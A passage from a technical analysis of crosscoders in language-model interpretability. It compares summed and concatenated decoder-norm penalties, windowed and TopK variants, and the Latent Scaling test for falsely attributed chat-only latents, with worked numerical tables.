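Demou and colleagues later obtained what looks like the opposite result. In all four language models they studied, ordinary crosscoders over eight layers reconstructed worse than single-layer autoencoders, with squared error about 20% higher in GPT-2 Small and about twice as high in Gemma 2 2B. But they made a different comparison. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, so eight autoencoders would have eight times as many in total as the crosscoder. This corresponds to Anthropic's comparison at equal compute, where the crosscoder also did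 worse.

The crosscoder kept an average of 64 latents active per token for all eight layers together, while eight autoencoders with the same setting keep 64 active each, or 512 in total. The crosscoder was therefore eight times as sparse by global L0, but about equally sparse by the latent-layer count, because its latents had substantial decoder norms at almost all eight layers. Despite its higher error, a crosscoder could still have the better frontier for global L0. These crosscoders had no decoder-norm penalty, so the result doesn't help in choosing between $S$ and $J$.

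### Crosscoders limited to a window of layers

Lindsey and colleagues tried to save compute by letting each latent read from and write to only a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. With $K = 1$ this is a set of single-layer autoencoders, and with $K = 18$ it would be the global crosscoder for an 18-layer model.

They didn't find the intermediate window they had hoped for, one that would provide most of the benefit with a fraction of the compute. As they increased $K$, the loss changed roughly linearly from the autoencoders' value to the global crosscoder's. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller global one that took the same compute to train. They consider this consistent with the mostly gradual decoder profiles, which have no clear boundary where a window could end.

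The choice of penalty matters for interpreting this experiment. Consider a feature with a strength of 1 at all 18 layers. If no latent can write to more than $K$ layers, covering the feature takes $18/K$ latents:

| Window $K$ | Latents needed | Penalty under $S$ | Penalty under $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
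| 18 | 1 | 18 | 4.2 |

Under $J$, more than half of the total fall in this feature's penalty has already happened at a window of three layers. A plot of the loss against $K$ could then drop steeply and flatten, as it would if an intermediate window were efficient, even if the reconstructions were no better. Under $S$, this feature's penalty doesn't change with the window, so the steady improvement that the team measured must come from somewhere else, such as the latents that sharing frees for other features.

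A crosscoder whose latents each read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones needed about three to four times as many latents as the global crosscoder to perform equally well. Such a latent can still represent a persistent feature once, from the layer where it first appears, so writing to many layers probably doesn't fully explain why the global crosscoder needs fewer latents. Part of the advantage probably comes from reading several layers or from writing to layers before the one where the feature is easiest to detect. This variant was slightly less compute-efficient than separate autoencoders and slightly more compute-efficient than the global crosscoder.

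### Why the same λ is not an equal setting

For a latent with equal decoder norms at all 18 layers, switching from $S$ to $J$ at the same $\lambda$ divides the penalty by about 4.2. Training one crosscoder with each penalty and keeping $\lambda$ fixed therefore changes the strength of the penalty as well as its form.

In the three-feature example with $\lambda = 1.5$, $S$ leaves two latents and an error of 1.60, while $J$ leaves all three latents and no error apart from shrinkage. $S$ therefore gives the sparser dictionary in these two runs, and $J$ gives the more accurate one. We can't tell from this which penalty has the better trade-off, because the runs are at different points on their sparsity-reconstruction curves.

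Multiplying $\lambda$ by 4.2 under $J$ doesn't make the comparison equal either. The table shows the penalty per unit of activation, as a multiple of the original $\lambda$, for three latents with a decoder norm of 1 at each layer they write to.

| Latent writes to | $S$ | $J$, same $\lambda$ | $J$, $\lambda$ raised 4.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 18 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 5 layers | 5 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
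| 1 layer | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |

The higher coefficient gives fully shared latents the same penalty as under $S$, but it penalises a layer-specific latent more than four times as much as $S$ does. A smaller correction would suit the layer-specific latents better but penalise the shared ones less than $S$ does. The right correction therefore depends on the mix of latents that training produces, which is unknown beforehand and itself depends on the penalty.

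Delisle and Tan's two-input crosscoders show roughly how large the correction is in practice. They trained with three coefficients, so one can estimate the $\lambda$ at which $J$ would have reached the same global L0 as $S$ by interpolating between their concatenated runs on logarithmic scales. To match a summed run at $\lambda = 0.003$, $J$ would have needed a coefficient about 1.3 times as large, both for the pair of layers and for the pair of checkpoints. This is close to the maximum ratio of 1.41 for two inputs, as expected if most latents wrote to both inputs with fairly similar norms. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the factor is only about 1.1 for the layers and 1.2 for the checkpoints. Exclusive latents were much more common in those summed runs, and $S$ and $J$ are nearly the same for such latents. With three coefficients and one seed these are rough estimates, but they suggest that equal coefficients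 already give a noticeable mismatch with two inputs. The mismatch could be several times larger with 18 layers.

### What a fair comparison would require

The two penalties can be compared by training a series of crosscoders with each, over a range of $\lambda$ wide enough that the resulting sparsities overlap, and measuring the reconstruction errors at equal sparsity. For an 18-layer crosscoder, the largest coefficient for $J$ should be at least four times the largest for $S$.

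Each trained crosscoder should then appear on two plots, one of error against global L0 and one of error against the latent-layer count. According to the derivations, $J$ should have the lower curve on the first plot and $S$ on the second. If $J$ were lower on both, the summed norm would lose its main advantage for describing single layers, leaving only its tendency to produce layer-specific latents and its comparable loss. If the curves nearly coincided on the first plot, Anthropic's frontier claim would matter little in practice.

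*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) provides a precedent for reporting several counts. It introduces a method that splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into sparse parts, and compares this method with two kinds of transcoder on a four-layer language model. The paper plots reconstruction quality against three measures of sparsity so that the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used. One measure adjusts for latents that affect several layers. Another adds up the parameters of everything active on a token, so a latent with many decoder vectors counts for more than a latent with one. In a crosscoder whose layers have equal width, the number of active decoder parameters, excluding zero vectors, is proportional to the latent-layer count. Global L0, by contrast, counts a shared latent once, although describing it fully may require 18 different directions.

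On the second plot, a cut-off at exactly zero would make $J$ look worse than necessary. It would be better to delete the smallest contributions from both kinds of crosscoder step by step and record the error each time. If deleting most of a $J$ crosscoder's weak layers raised the error only slightly, it might come close to $S$ even on the second plot. Refitting the decoders with the activations held fixed would also reduce the effect of shrinkage, which differs between the penalties at the same sparsity.

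Several other settings should be the same for both penalties. The number of latents matters because $S$ may use several latents for one feature and so run out of latents sooner. It would be worth repeating the comparison with a larger dictionary. Layer scaling matters because it changes the thresholds under $S$. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains transcoders that write to several layers, normalises the inputs and outputs at every layer to the same expected length before training, so that errors at different layers are on a similar scale. A comparison of $S$ and $J$ could do the same if both the penalty and the error use the rescaled activations. However, it seems fairer to tune the initial decoder norm separately for each penalty.

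Delisle and Tan found that one direction dominates the activations in many layers, so a low total error can hide poor reconstruction of everything else. In Pythia-1.4B, their standard single-layer autoencoder left only 0.9% of the total variance unexplained but 22% of the variance outside that direction. Two crosscoders could therefore have almost the same total error but differ considerably in how well they reconstruct the other directions, which contain most of the features a researcher would want to study. Also plotting the error outside each layer's dominant direction would show this difference.

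## Do decoder norms show at which layers a feature is present?

A latent's decoder norms do not always show at which layers its feature is present. The feature can be present at a layer where the norm is near zero, and the norm can be large at a layer the latent hardly uses. So if the norm is large at layers 5 to 9 and near zero elsewhere, the feature is not necessarily present at those five layers only.

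### How a zero norm can hide a feature

Most of the evidence on misleading zeros comes from Minder and colleagues, who trained summed-norm crosscoders on a base model and its chat version. They compare a latent's two decoder norms with the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{chat}} - n_{\text{base}}}{\max(n_{\text{chat}},\, n_{\text{base}})}\right).$$

$\Delta$ is 1 for a latent whose base norm is zero, 0 for one whose chat norm is zero, and 0.5 when the norms are equal. They call a latent chat-only if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, meaning its base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm, and shared if $\Delta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, meaning the smaller norm is at least 80% of the larger.

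A chat-only latent seems to represent something that the base model lacks. There are two ways in which this can be false.

In Complete Shrinkage, the base model has a weaker version of the feature, but the thresholding effect of the summed-norm penalty still sets the latent's base-model decoder norm to zero. The base model's share of the feature then stays in the reconstruction error.

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the feature in the base model, but through other latents. This is possible because the summed penalty is the same for one shared latent as for a chat-only latent and a matching base-only latent.

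In the earlier example, a concept occurs in both models on 60% of its tokens, in only the chat model on 20%, and in only the base model on 20%. The two-latent dictionary has a chat-only latent that is active on 80% of these tokens. The base model also represents the concept on three quarters of the tokens where that latent is active, so the label "chat-only" is correct for only a quarter of them.

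### Latent Scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling, which ignores the base vector that the latent has learned. They take the latent's activations $f$ and its chat decoder vector $d$, choose a target $y$, and find the multiple of the latent's contribution that fits the target best:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \|\beta f(x)\, d - y(x)\|^2 = \frac{E[f\,(y \cdot d)]}{E[f^2]\,\|d\|^2}.$$

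Suppose the latent's activation is either 0 or 1, $d$ is a unit vector, and the target either contains the concept at strength $\alpha$ or lacks it. Then $\beta$ is $\alpha$ times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the target contains the concept.

They calculate $\beta$ for the base model and for the chat model and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the base model has little of what the latent represents, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. With the models' activations as targets, this finds false chat-only latents but not the reason for them. Two other targets separate the reasons:

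- For the **error ratio**, the target is what remains of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. A high ratio means that the base model contains something the crosscoder has failed to reconstruct, which indicates Complete Shrinkage.
- For the **reconstruction ratio**, the target is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. A high ratio means that other latents already supply the same content in the base model, which indicates Latent Decoupling.

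They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The table applies both ratios to four invented cases. In the first, the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, with a threshold of 0.5. The other three cases leave out shrinkage.

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Accepted as chat-specific? |
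|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker in the base model, base norm shrunk to zero | 0.4 | 0 | No |
| Concept split between two latents, with shares of 60, 20 and 20% | 0 | 0.75 | No |
| Absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Shared latent supplies 2 in both models, chat-only latent adds 1 | 0 | 0.67 | No |

The last case is a problem for the test. On certain tokens, the chat model represents something at three times the strength of the chat-only latent's contribution. A shared latent accounts for the two thirds that both models have in common, and the chat-only latent correctly describes the third that only the chat model has. But the chat-only latent's two ratios look like those of a decoupled latent. A high reconstruction ratio therefore shows that the base model has similar content on the same tokens, but not that the crosscoder should have used one shared latent.

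### What the test found in real models

Minder and colleagues trained their main crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The crosscoder had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. Classified by decoder norm, 3,176 latents were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only and 53,569 were shared.

They then computed the ratios for the chat-only latents on 50 million tokens, with a sample of shared latents for comparison. Many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared ones, and error ratios went up to about 0.5. In an appendix, they count a latent as falsely attributed if its ratio is above 0.6, and they repeat the analysis on four other pairs of models:

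| Pair of models | Latents that seem specific to the retrained model | Falsely attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version of it | 246 | 95.5% |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% |

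In every pair, about half or more of the apparently specific latents were false. The share was highest for the two narrow kinds of retraining, where one would expect few real differences. But those pairs had far fewer false latents, 235 and 58 compared with 2,132 for the first pair. The lower counts fit the two explanations, because both require some difference between the models: a feature must be weaker in one of them or occur on different tokens. They also agree with Delisle and Tan's finding that two identical copies of a layer produced no exclusive latents.

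Minder and colleagues saw the same problem when they applied the test to a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same two Gemma models. The overlap in reconstruction ratios was similar, and the error ratios were even higher. Minder and colleagues found far fewer false latents when they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK.

It is less clear how many of the false latents come from the tie between merged and split latents. The appendix's description of the medical pair calls the ratio above 0.6 a reconstruction ratio. If that holds for the whole table, most of the false latents look like cases of Latent Decoupling. But the 109 pairs of twins with nearly the same direction can account for at most 3.4% of the chat-only latents. In the other cases, several base latents would have to supply the content together. The tie doesn't automatically extend to those cases, because replacing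 one vector of length 1 with two perpendicular vectors that add up to it raises the summed penalty from 1 to 1.41, unless those latents are already active for other reasons. Some of the false latents may therefore be like the last case in the table of invented examples, where the chat model strengthens something that both models have.

In the Gemma crosscoder, latents that were active more often had higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). This doesn't follow directly from the single-latent calculation, where the threshold for a latent with constant activation depends on the activation's strength, not its frequency. The correlation might arise because frequent latents have weaker activations, but the published analysis doesn't test this.

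### Do the chat-only latents affect behaviour?

Latent Scaling measures how well latents fit activations, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether it identifies latents that matter for the chat model's behaviour. They ran the base model up to layer 13, added the chat decoder contributions of a chosen set of latents to its activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The closer the output is to the chat model's normal output, the more of the difference between the models those latents account for. They compared the two next-token distributions on 512 conversations using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

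They ranked the 3,176 chat-only latents by relative norm difference and found that the top half brought the output no closer to the chat model's than the bottom half did, and in some comparisons did worse. When they ranked the same latents by Latent Scaling, the more chat-specific half brought the output clearly closer than the other half did, especially over the first nine tokens of a response. This is consistent with a separate test using an automatic interpretability score, in which the latents most affected by both errors were the hardest to interpret.

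This is good evidence that Latent Scaling measures something real, but weaker evidence against decoder norms in general. Every latent in the ranking already had a base norm of at most a fifth of its chat norm, so the comparison doesn't test whether norms can distinguish chat-only latents from shared ones. It shows only that a base norm of 1% of the chat norm is no better a sign than one of 15%.

In the same experiment, swapping in the chat model's entire reconstruction removed 59% of the KL divergence over full responses, but swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error removed slightly more. Much of the difference between the two models was therefore in the part of the activations that the crosscoder had not learned. A feature that no latent represents has no decoder profile, so decoder profiles can't show that a layer lacks a feature.

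### From two models to many layers

Minder and colleagues compared two models at a single layer. Nobody seems to have run Latent Scaling on a crosscoder that compares layers of one model. Some parts of their result carry over to that setting better than others.

The two errors should also occur across layers, since both follow from the penalty, which has the same form for layers as for models. The loss that Minder and colleagues print uses the length of each model's error vector, while Lindsey and colleagues use its square. This changes the threshold, but a layer's decoder norm still becomes nonzero only if increasing it improves the reconstruction at more than a minimum rate. The tie between merged and split latents doesn't depend on the error term, because their reconstructions are identical.

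The error rates for models don't carry over to layers, because they depend on the data. There are reasons to think they are higher for layers. A latent over 18 layers has 18 norms that the threshold can set to zero, and many features seem to fade gradually with depth, which leaves their norms at some layers close to the threshold. There are also many more ways to split a feature across layers than across models. A feature present at all 18 layers can be split into runs of neighbouring layers in $2^{17}$, or 131,072, ways, all with the same summed penalty.

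However, splitting a feature uses up latents, and a crosscoder uses far fewer if it represents a feature that persists across 18 layers only once. In Delisle and Tan's comparison of layers 12 and 16, only about 1% of latents were exclusive to one layer at the highest penalty coefficient. Even if none of these were truly exclusive, the error would affect a small part of that dictionary.

A false chat-only latent suggests that retraining created a concept when it didn't, while a false zero at the edge of a profile only makes a feature seem to begin a little late or end a little early. Decoupling can be more misleading than a false zero. If the crosscoder split a feature present at all 18 layers into one latent for layers 1 to 9 and another for layers 10 to 18, the profiles would suggest that one feature ends at layer 9 and a new one begins at layer 10. A researcher can check for this by looking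 for latents with nearly the same activations and adding up their decoder vectors at each layer before reading the profile.

Latent Scaling would need one change before it could be used to compare layers, because it searches the base model for the latent's chat direction. That is reasonable for two closely related models. In the Gemma crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. But decoder directions differ much more between layers. If a feature's direction at layer 12 were 60 degrees away from its direction at layer 16, searching layer 12 for the layer 16 direction would find only half of the feature, even if it were equally strong at both layers.

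Fitting the direction as well as the length can avoid this. The refit computes the least-squares vector from the single-latent derivation for each layer. In the example with true strengths (3, 1, 0.2) and learned norms (2.5, 0.5, 0), it would recover all three strengths, including the 0.2 that the summed penalty had set to zero.

The drawback is that a fitted vector is never exactly zero on real data. If the error left by the other latents typically has ten times the norm of the latent's contribution, and the latent is active on 10,000 tokens, chance alone produces a fitted strength of about 0.1. Fitting the vector on each half of the tokens and taking the dot product of the two fitted vectors removes this bias on average, although estimates for rare latents would still be noisy.

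### Large norms at layers that a latent hardly reads

The opposite error is to infer from a large norm that a layer matters to a latent. Demou and colleagues tested this in *fmxcoders* on eight neighbouring residual-stream layers in each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They use two measures with the same form:

$$c^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_l n_l}{\max_l n_l}, \qquad c^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l}, \qquad s_l = E\left[\frac{|f(x) - f(M_l x)|}{f(x) + \epsilon}\right].$$

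Here $n_l$ is the decoder norm at layer $l$, $M_l x$ is the input with layer $l$'s activations set to zero, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The second measure, functional coherence, is the measure of dependence described earlier, and the first, norm coherence, applies the same formula to decoder norms. Both range from 1 to 8.

In ordinary crosscoders on Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, while the average functional coherence was about 2. A norm coherence of 7 means that a latent's seven smaller decoder norms average 86% of its largest. A latent can have a functional coherence of 2 because two layers matter equally and the rest not at all, or because one layer dominates and the other seven each matter a seventh as much.

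The formula as printed leaves open whether the average includes tokens on which the latent is inactive. If masking a layer turns the latent on for such a token, the change is divided by $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ alone, so that single token could outweigh millions of others. The average presumably covers only tokens on which the latent is active, since the results would otherwise be hard to interpret.

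### Reading and writing are different things

Demou and colleagues conclude that norm coherence is misleading and that ordinary crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. The first conclusion is right if one uses decoder norms to judge which layers a latent depends on. But decoder norms are the lengths of the vectors a latent writes, while functional coherence measures what it reads.

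Suppose a feature is equally strong at two layers. One encoder estimates it from the first layer alone, and another takes half its estimate from each layer. Without noise, both encoders give the same activation on every token, so their best decoder vectors are the same, with norms of (1, 1). The functional coherence is 1 for the first encoder and 2 for the second. In this case, the flat decoder profile correctly shows that both layers contain the feature, while the functional coherence of 1 shows only that one layer was enough to detect it.

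Their own examples fit this explanation. They come from an improved crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B:

| What the latent responds to | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Words for negative feelings | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Closing brackets | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The encoder can easily detect whether a token is a digit from any layer that still carries the token's identity, so it gains little from reading several. Even so, the residual stream can carry that information through all eight layers.

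A latent can also read a layer where its feature is absent. Suppose the network first computes a latent's feature between layers 12 and 16. Subtracting a reading at layer 12 from one at layer 16 could help the encoder isolate what is new. Masking layer 12 would then change the activation considerably, although the right decoder norm there is zero. Functional coherence is therefore no better than the decoder norm as a measure of presence, because it measures how much the encoder relies on a layer.

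### What the result means for the two penalties

Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK without a norm penalty, so their experiment tests neither the summed nor the concatenated penalty. The selection rule, as they describe it, doesn't use decoder norms either, and they didn't normalise the decoder during training. They leave the L1 penalty to future work.

Without a norm penalty, each decoder vector can be the best fit to its layer, and a feature's decoder norms should be fairly similar across neighbouring layers of a residual stream. A crosscoder trained on the same activations with a summed-norm penalty should have norms that vary more between layers.

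The gap between reading and writing, however, probably exists under both penalties, because neither includes the encoder. The general warning therefore applies to penalised crosscoders too, though the figures of 7 and 2 may not.

As a remedy, Demou and colleagues propose combining the shared weight patterns and layer masking described earlier, with each layer having a 5% chance of being masked on each token. This doubled functional coherence and produced many more latents that a language model judged to have a coherent meaning. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the number rose from 405 to 3,319.

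Another of their results is evidence against the idea that latents become more meaningful when they read more layers. With the shared patterns alone, cross-layer reading did not increase (functional coherence stayed at about 2), yet these latents were the best at classifying texts. On Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 score of the single best latent on six classification tasks was 51 for the ordinary crosscoder, 82 with the shared patterns alone and 73 with masking as well.

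### Profiles that fade and directions that drift

Most decoder-norm profiles in the 18-layer crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues peak at one layer and fade on both sides, while those in *fmxcoders* are flat. The two results are compatible because *fmxcoders* covers only eight neighbouring layers from the middle of a network, a small part of the range over which norms can change, and because Lindsey and colleagues used the summed penalty, which makes uneven profiles more uneven.

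A gradual decline also has several possible causes besides a weakening feature. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations before training, so a norm measures the feature's strength relative to everything else at that layer. If the typical length of the activations doubles between layers 6 and 12 and the network carries the feature unchanged, its normalised strength halves and the profile declines. Converting the norms back to the layers' original units would reveal this. The plotted profiles are also rescaled to a maximum of 1, so they don't show how strong one latent is compared with another.

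A gradual rise in decoder norm across layers is just as ambiguous. We would expect one if several layers each supply part of the feature, which is called cross-layer superposition. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also produce the whole feature and the next could amplify it. They suggest distinguishing the two cases through circuit analysis, which means studying how the network computes the feature.

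For most latents, decoder directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. Some latents kept nearly the same direction wherever their norm was appreciable. In others, the direction changed over about the same range of layers as the norm. One latent persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the residual stream doesn't simply pass these features along.

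One possible mechanism is that an MLP copies many features to a new direction without otherwise transforming them. Their crosscoder on the activations before and after an MLP suggests this, because among latents with considerable decoder norms on both sides, the two decoder directions were positively but only weakly correlated on average, with wide variation.

A less interesting explanation for some of the drift is that a decoder vector contains whatever tends to occur at that layer when the latent is active, including other features. Suppose the network carries a feature unchanged with a strength of 1, and from layer 10 on always computes a second feature of the same strength, in a perpendicular direction, whenever the first is present. The best decoder vector is then the first feature's direction up to layer 9 and the sum of both from layer 10 on. Its norm rises from 1 to 1.41 and its direction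 turns by 45 degrees, although the first feature's strength and direction stay the same. Neither penalty prevents this, because both allow one latent to combine features that occur together at the same layer.

### How much a profile can support

Under the summed penalty, a decoder norm of zero is best read as an upper limit on a feature's strength at that layer. In the calculation for one isolated latent, the penalty subtracts the same threshold $t$ at every layer, so one can calculate $t$ and add it to any nonzero norm to estimate the feature's strength there. Where the norm is zero, the strength is at most $t$.

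What a zero means therefore depends on how strong the latent is elsewhere. Take two latents over two layers, both with a threshold of 0.05:

| Learned norms | Estimated strength at layer 1 | Strength at layer 2 | Layer 2 relative to layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0) | 1 | at most 0.05 | at most 5% |
| (0.05, 0) | 0.10 | at most 0.05 | at most 50% |

By their relative norms, both latents are completely specific to layer 1. This is nearly correct for the first, but the second could represent a feature that is half as strong at layer 2 as at layer 1. Apparent layer specificity is therefore least reliable for weak latents, and the error ratios of up to 0.5 in the Gemma crosscoder show that such cases are not just theoretical. The limit also applies only to what the other latents leave unexplained, so it does not rule out Latent Decoupling.

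Under the concatenated penalty, the same calculation leaves the ratios between the layers' decoder norms unchanged, so they need no correction. But a small nonzero norm can reflect either a weak version of the feature or something merely correlated with it, and a cut-off doesn't separate the two cases. Deleting the small vector and measuring how much the layer's reconstruction error rises at least shows whether the vector contributes noticeably.

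With either penalty, a feature can be present at a layer without the network using it there. *Crosscoding Through Time* measures presence and use separately for training checkpoints of a model. It uses relative decoder norms to assign latents to checkpoints. It also sets a latent's activation to zero and records how much this changes a measure of the model's preference for the correct completion at each checkpoint.

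A similar test for layers would subtract the latent's contribution from the activations at one layer and measure how the output changes. This test requires more care than the one for checkpoints, which are separate networks. Removing the contribution from the residual stream after layer 5 also removes it from every later layer that would have inherited it, so the effect includes all later uses of the feature. If the contribution is removed after layer 6 instead, layer 6 can still use it. The difference between the two effects gives a rough estimate of how much layer 6 itself relies on the feature.

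## Does the choice of norm still matter under TopK and saturating penalties?

The derivations so far assume a penalty proportional to activation times decoder size, but many crosscoders from 2025 and 2026 instead use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token and sets the others to zero, or BatchTopK, which fixes the total across a batch. One reason is convenience. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* says that most people who train single-layer autoencoders prefer BatchTopK to JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned activation threshold, because BatchTopK is much easier to train. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* adds a reason specific to crosscoders, which is that Minder and colleagues found misleading model-specific latents under the summed-norm penalty.

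Without a norm penalty, nothing drives a weak decoder vector to zero. *Cross-Layer TopK* trains transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model, using weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each optimiser step. But with its learning rates and number of steps, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 4% over the whole run, and by the same proportion at every layer.

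The choice between $S$ and $J$ can still matter because TopK keeps only the highest-scoring latents active, and the score can include the decoder norm.

### Decoder norms in the selection score

The simplest score is the activation itself. *Reference Feature Atlases* describes its selection rule as using this score, as do Demou and colleagues. This score has its own rescaling loophole. Doubling a latent's encoder weights and bias and halving its decoder vectors leaves its contribution unchanged but moves it up the ranking.

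Multiplying the activation by the decoder's norm prevents this. Minder and colleagues use the summed norm, which gives the score $f_i S_i$, and *Cross-Layer TopK* uses the concatenated norm, which gives $f_i J_i$. The transcoders in *Cross-Layer TopK* are causal, but either score can be computed for any dictionary that writes to several layers.

The scores can disagree. Suppose there is room for only one more active latent, and two candidates both have an activation of 1 and would add perpendicular vectors to the reconstruction:

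| Latent | Decoder profile | Summed score | Concatenated score | Squared error if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The summed score keeps B and the concatenated score keeps A, which reverses the effect of the two norms in a penalty. $S$ exceeds $J$ most for latents spread evenly over many layers. As a penalty, $S$ therefore penalises spread latents more than $J$ does, but as a selection score it favours them, because selection keeps the latents with the largest scores.

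The same reversal affects features that are weak at every layer. In the earlier example, the summed penalty removed a feature with a strength of 0.4 at each of four layers, and the concatenated penalty kept it. If the last place must go to either that feature or one with a strength of 1 at a single layer, the summed score selects the four-layer feature (1.6 against 1), whereas the concatenated score selects the single-layer one (1 against 0.8).

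The concatenated score has a clear justification, because it measures how much reconstruction error results from dropping a latent. Let $e$ be the error of the joined reconstruction before latent $i$ is dropped, and $d_i$ the latent's joined decoder vector. Dropping the latent changes the squared error to

$$\|e + f_i d_i\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2 f_i\, e \cdot d_i + f_i^2 J_i^2.$$

The middle term can have either sign on a single token, but it averages to zero over all tokens if $d_i$ is the least-squares fit for the latent's activations, as it should be after training on reconstruction error alone. The average increase in error is then the average of $(f_i J_i)^2$, the squared concatenated score. If all the latents add perpendicular vectors that together reproduce the activations exactly, keeping the latents with the highest concatenated scores gives the lowest possible error for that number of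 latents.

The latent-layer count does not similarly justify the summed score. In the table, keeping B leaves a larger error than keeping A and uses four latent-layer pairs instead of one. More generally, whenever $f S$ is larger for B but $f J$ is larger for A, $S/J$ must be larger for B, so the summed score keeps the latent that contributes less and has the larger effective number of layers.

The size of this effect depends on the number of layers. In an 18-layer crosscoder, a latent with equal norms in every layer can displace a single-layer latent whose contribution is up to 4.2 times as long, or 18 times as large when squared. With two models or two layers, the limits are 1.41 and 2. The choice of norm affects only latents close to the cut-off, because those with very high or very low scores get the same result under both norms.

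### What BatchTopK changed in the comparison of two models

Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same layer of the same two Gemma models as their summed-norm crosscoder, and chose settings that gave both an L0 of about 100. Judged by decoder norms, the BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer chat-only latents than the summed-norm crosscoder's 3,176. But most of the BatchTopK chat-only latents passed the Latent Scaling test, which checks whether the base model also contains what a latent represents, while most of the 3,176 failed it. The BatchTopK chat-only latents had error ratios near zero and reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared latents, so there was little sign of Complete Shrinkage or Latent Decoupling.

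BatchTopK did more than discard the doubtful cases. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norm differences. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried, even though the BatchTopK set had to include latents below the usual chat-only cut-off to reach that number.

The relative norm difference also became informative in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where its correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. These are presumably absolute values, since a more chat-specific latent should have a higher norm difference and lower ratios. Minder and colleagues report similar effects for chat models in the Llama 3 family and for models retrained on medical knowledge or reasoning.

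They then repeated their causal test, splitting the 3,176 highest-ranked BatchTopK latents into halves by relative norm difference. Over nine tokens near the start of a response, adding the upper half's contributions to the base model's activations reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's output by 50%, while adding the lower half's reduced it by only 6%. In the summed-norm crosscoder, the same ranking had failed to identify the more useful half.

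However, the two crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference between the models. Swapping in all the latents reduced the divergence almost equally in both, including by 78% over the nine early tokens. When Minder and colleagues ranked the summed-norm crosscoder's latents by Latent Scaling instead, the better half did nearly as well as the better half from BatchTopK. So the summed-norm crosscoder had also learned useful chat-specific latents, but its decoder norms did not distinguish them from the false ones.

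Minder and colleagues give two reasons why BatchTopK should help. One is that the loss no longer penalises decoder norms, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. The other is that latents compete for a limited number of active places, so it is wasteful to represent the same information twice. The earlier example of a concept that occurs in both models on 60% of its tokens, and in each model alone on 20%, makes the second reason more precise. The figures are averages over the tokens where the concept occurs, with $\lambda = 1$:

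| Dictionary | Summed penalty | Concatenated penalty | Active places used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model-specific latents | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One shared latent and two exclusive ones | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1 |

The summed penalty is the same for both dictionaries. BatchTopK favours the one with three latents, which leaves 0.6 of a place per token for other features. This is a larger relative advantage than the concatenated penalty gives. But that dictionary needs a third latent, so the advantage may not be decisive when latents are scarce.

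This experiment changed the sparsity rule but not the norm, since the penalty and the selection score both used the sum. This suggests that the false chat-only latents came from penalising the summed norm rather than from the sum itself. The summed score may even have made chat-only latents rarer than necessary. A chat-only latent has to be twice as strong in the chat model to get the same score as a latent with equal norms in both models, whereas 1.41 times as strong would be enough with the concatenated norm. Minder and colleagues did not train a BatchTopK crosscoder with the concatenated score, so it isn't clear whether this affected many latents.

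### Why did other TopK crosscoders have no exclusive latents?

The TopK crosscoders that Delisle and Tan trained had no latents exclusive to one input on any of the four activation pairs. This is the right result for the identical copies, but the results for layers 12 and 16 and for the two training checkpoints seem to conflict with the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found under BatchTopK.

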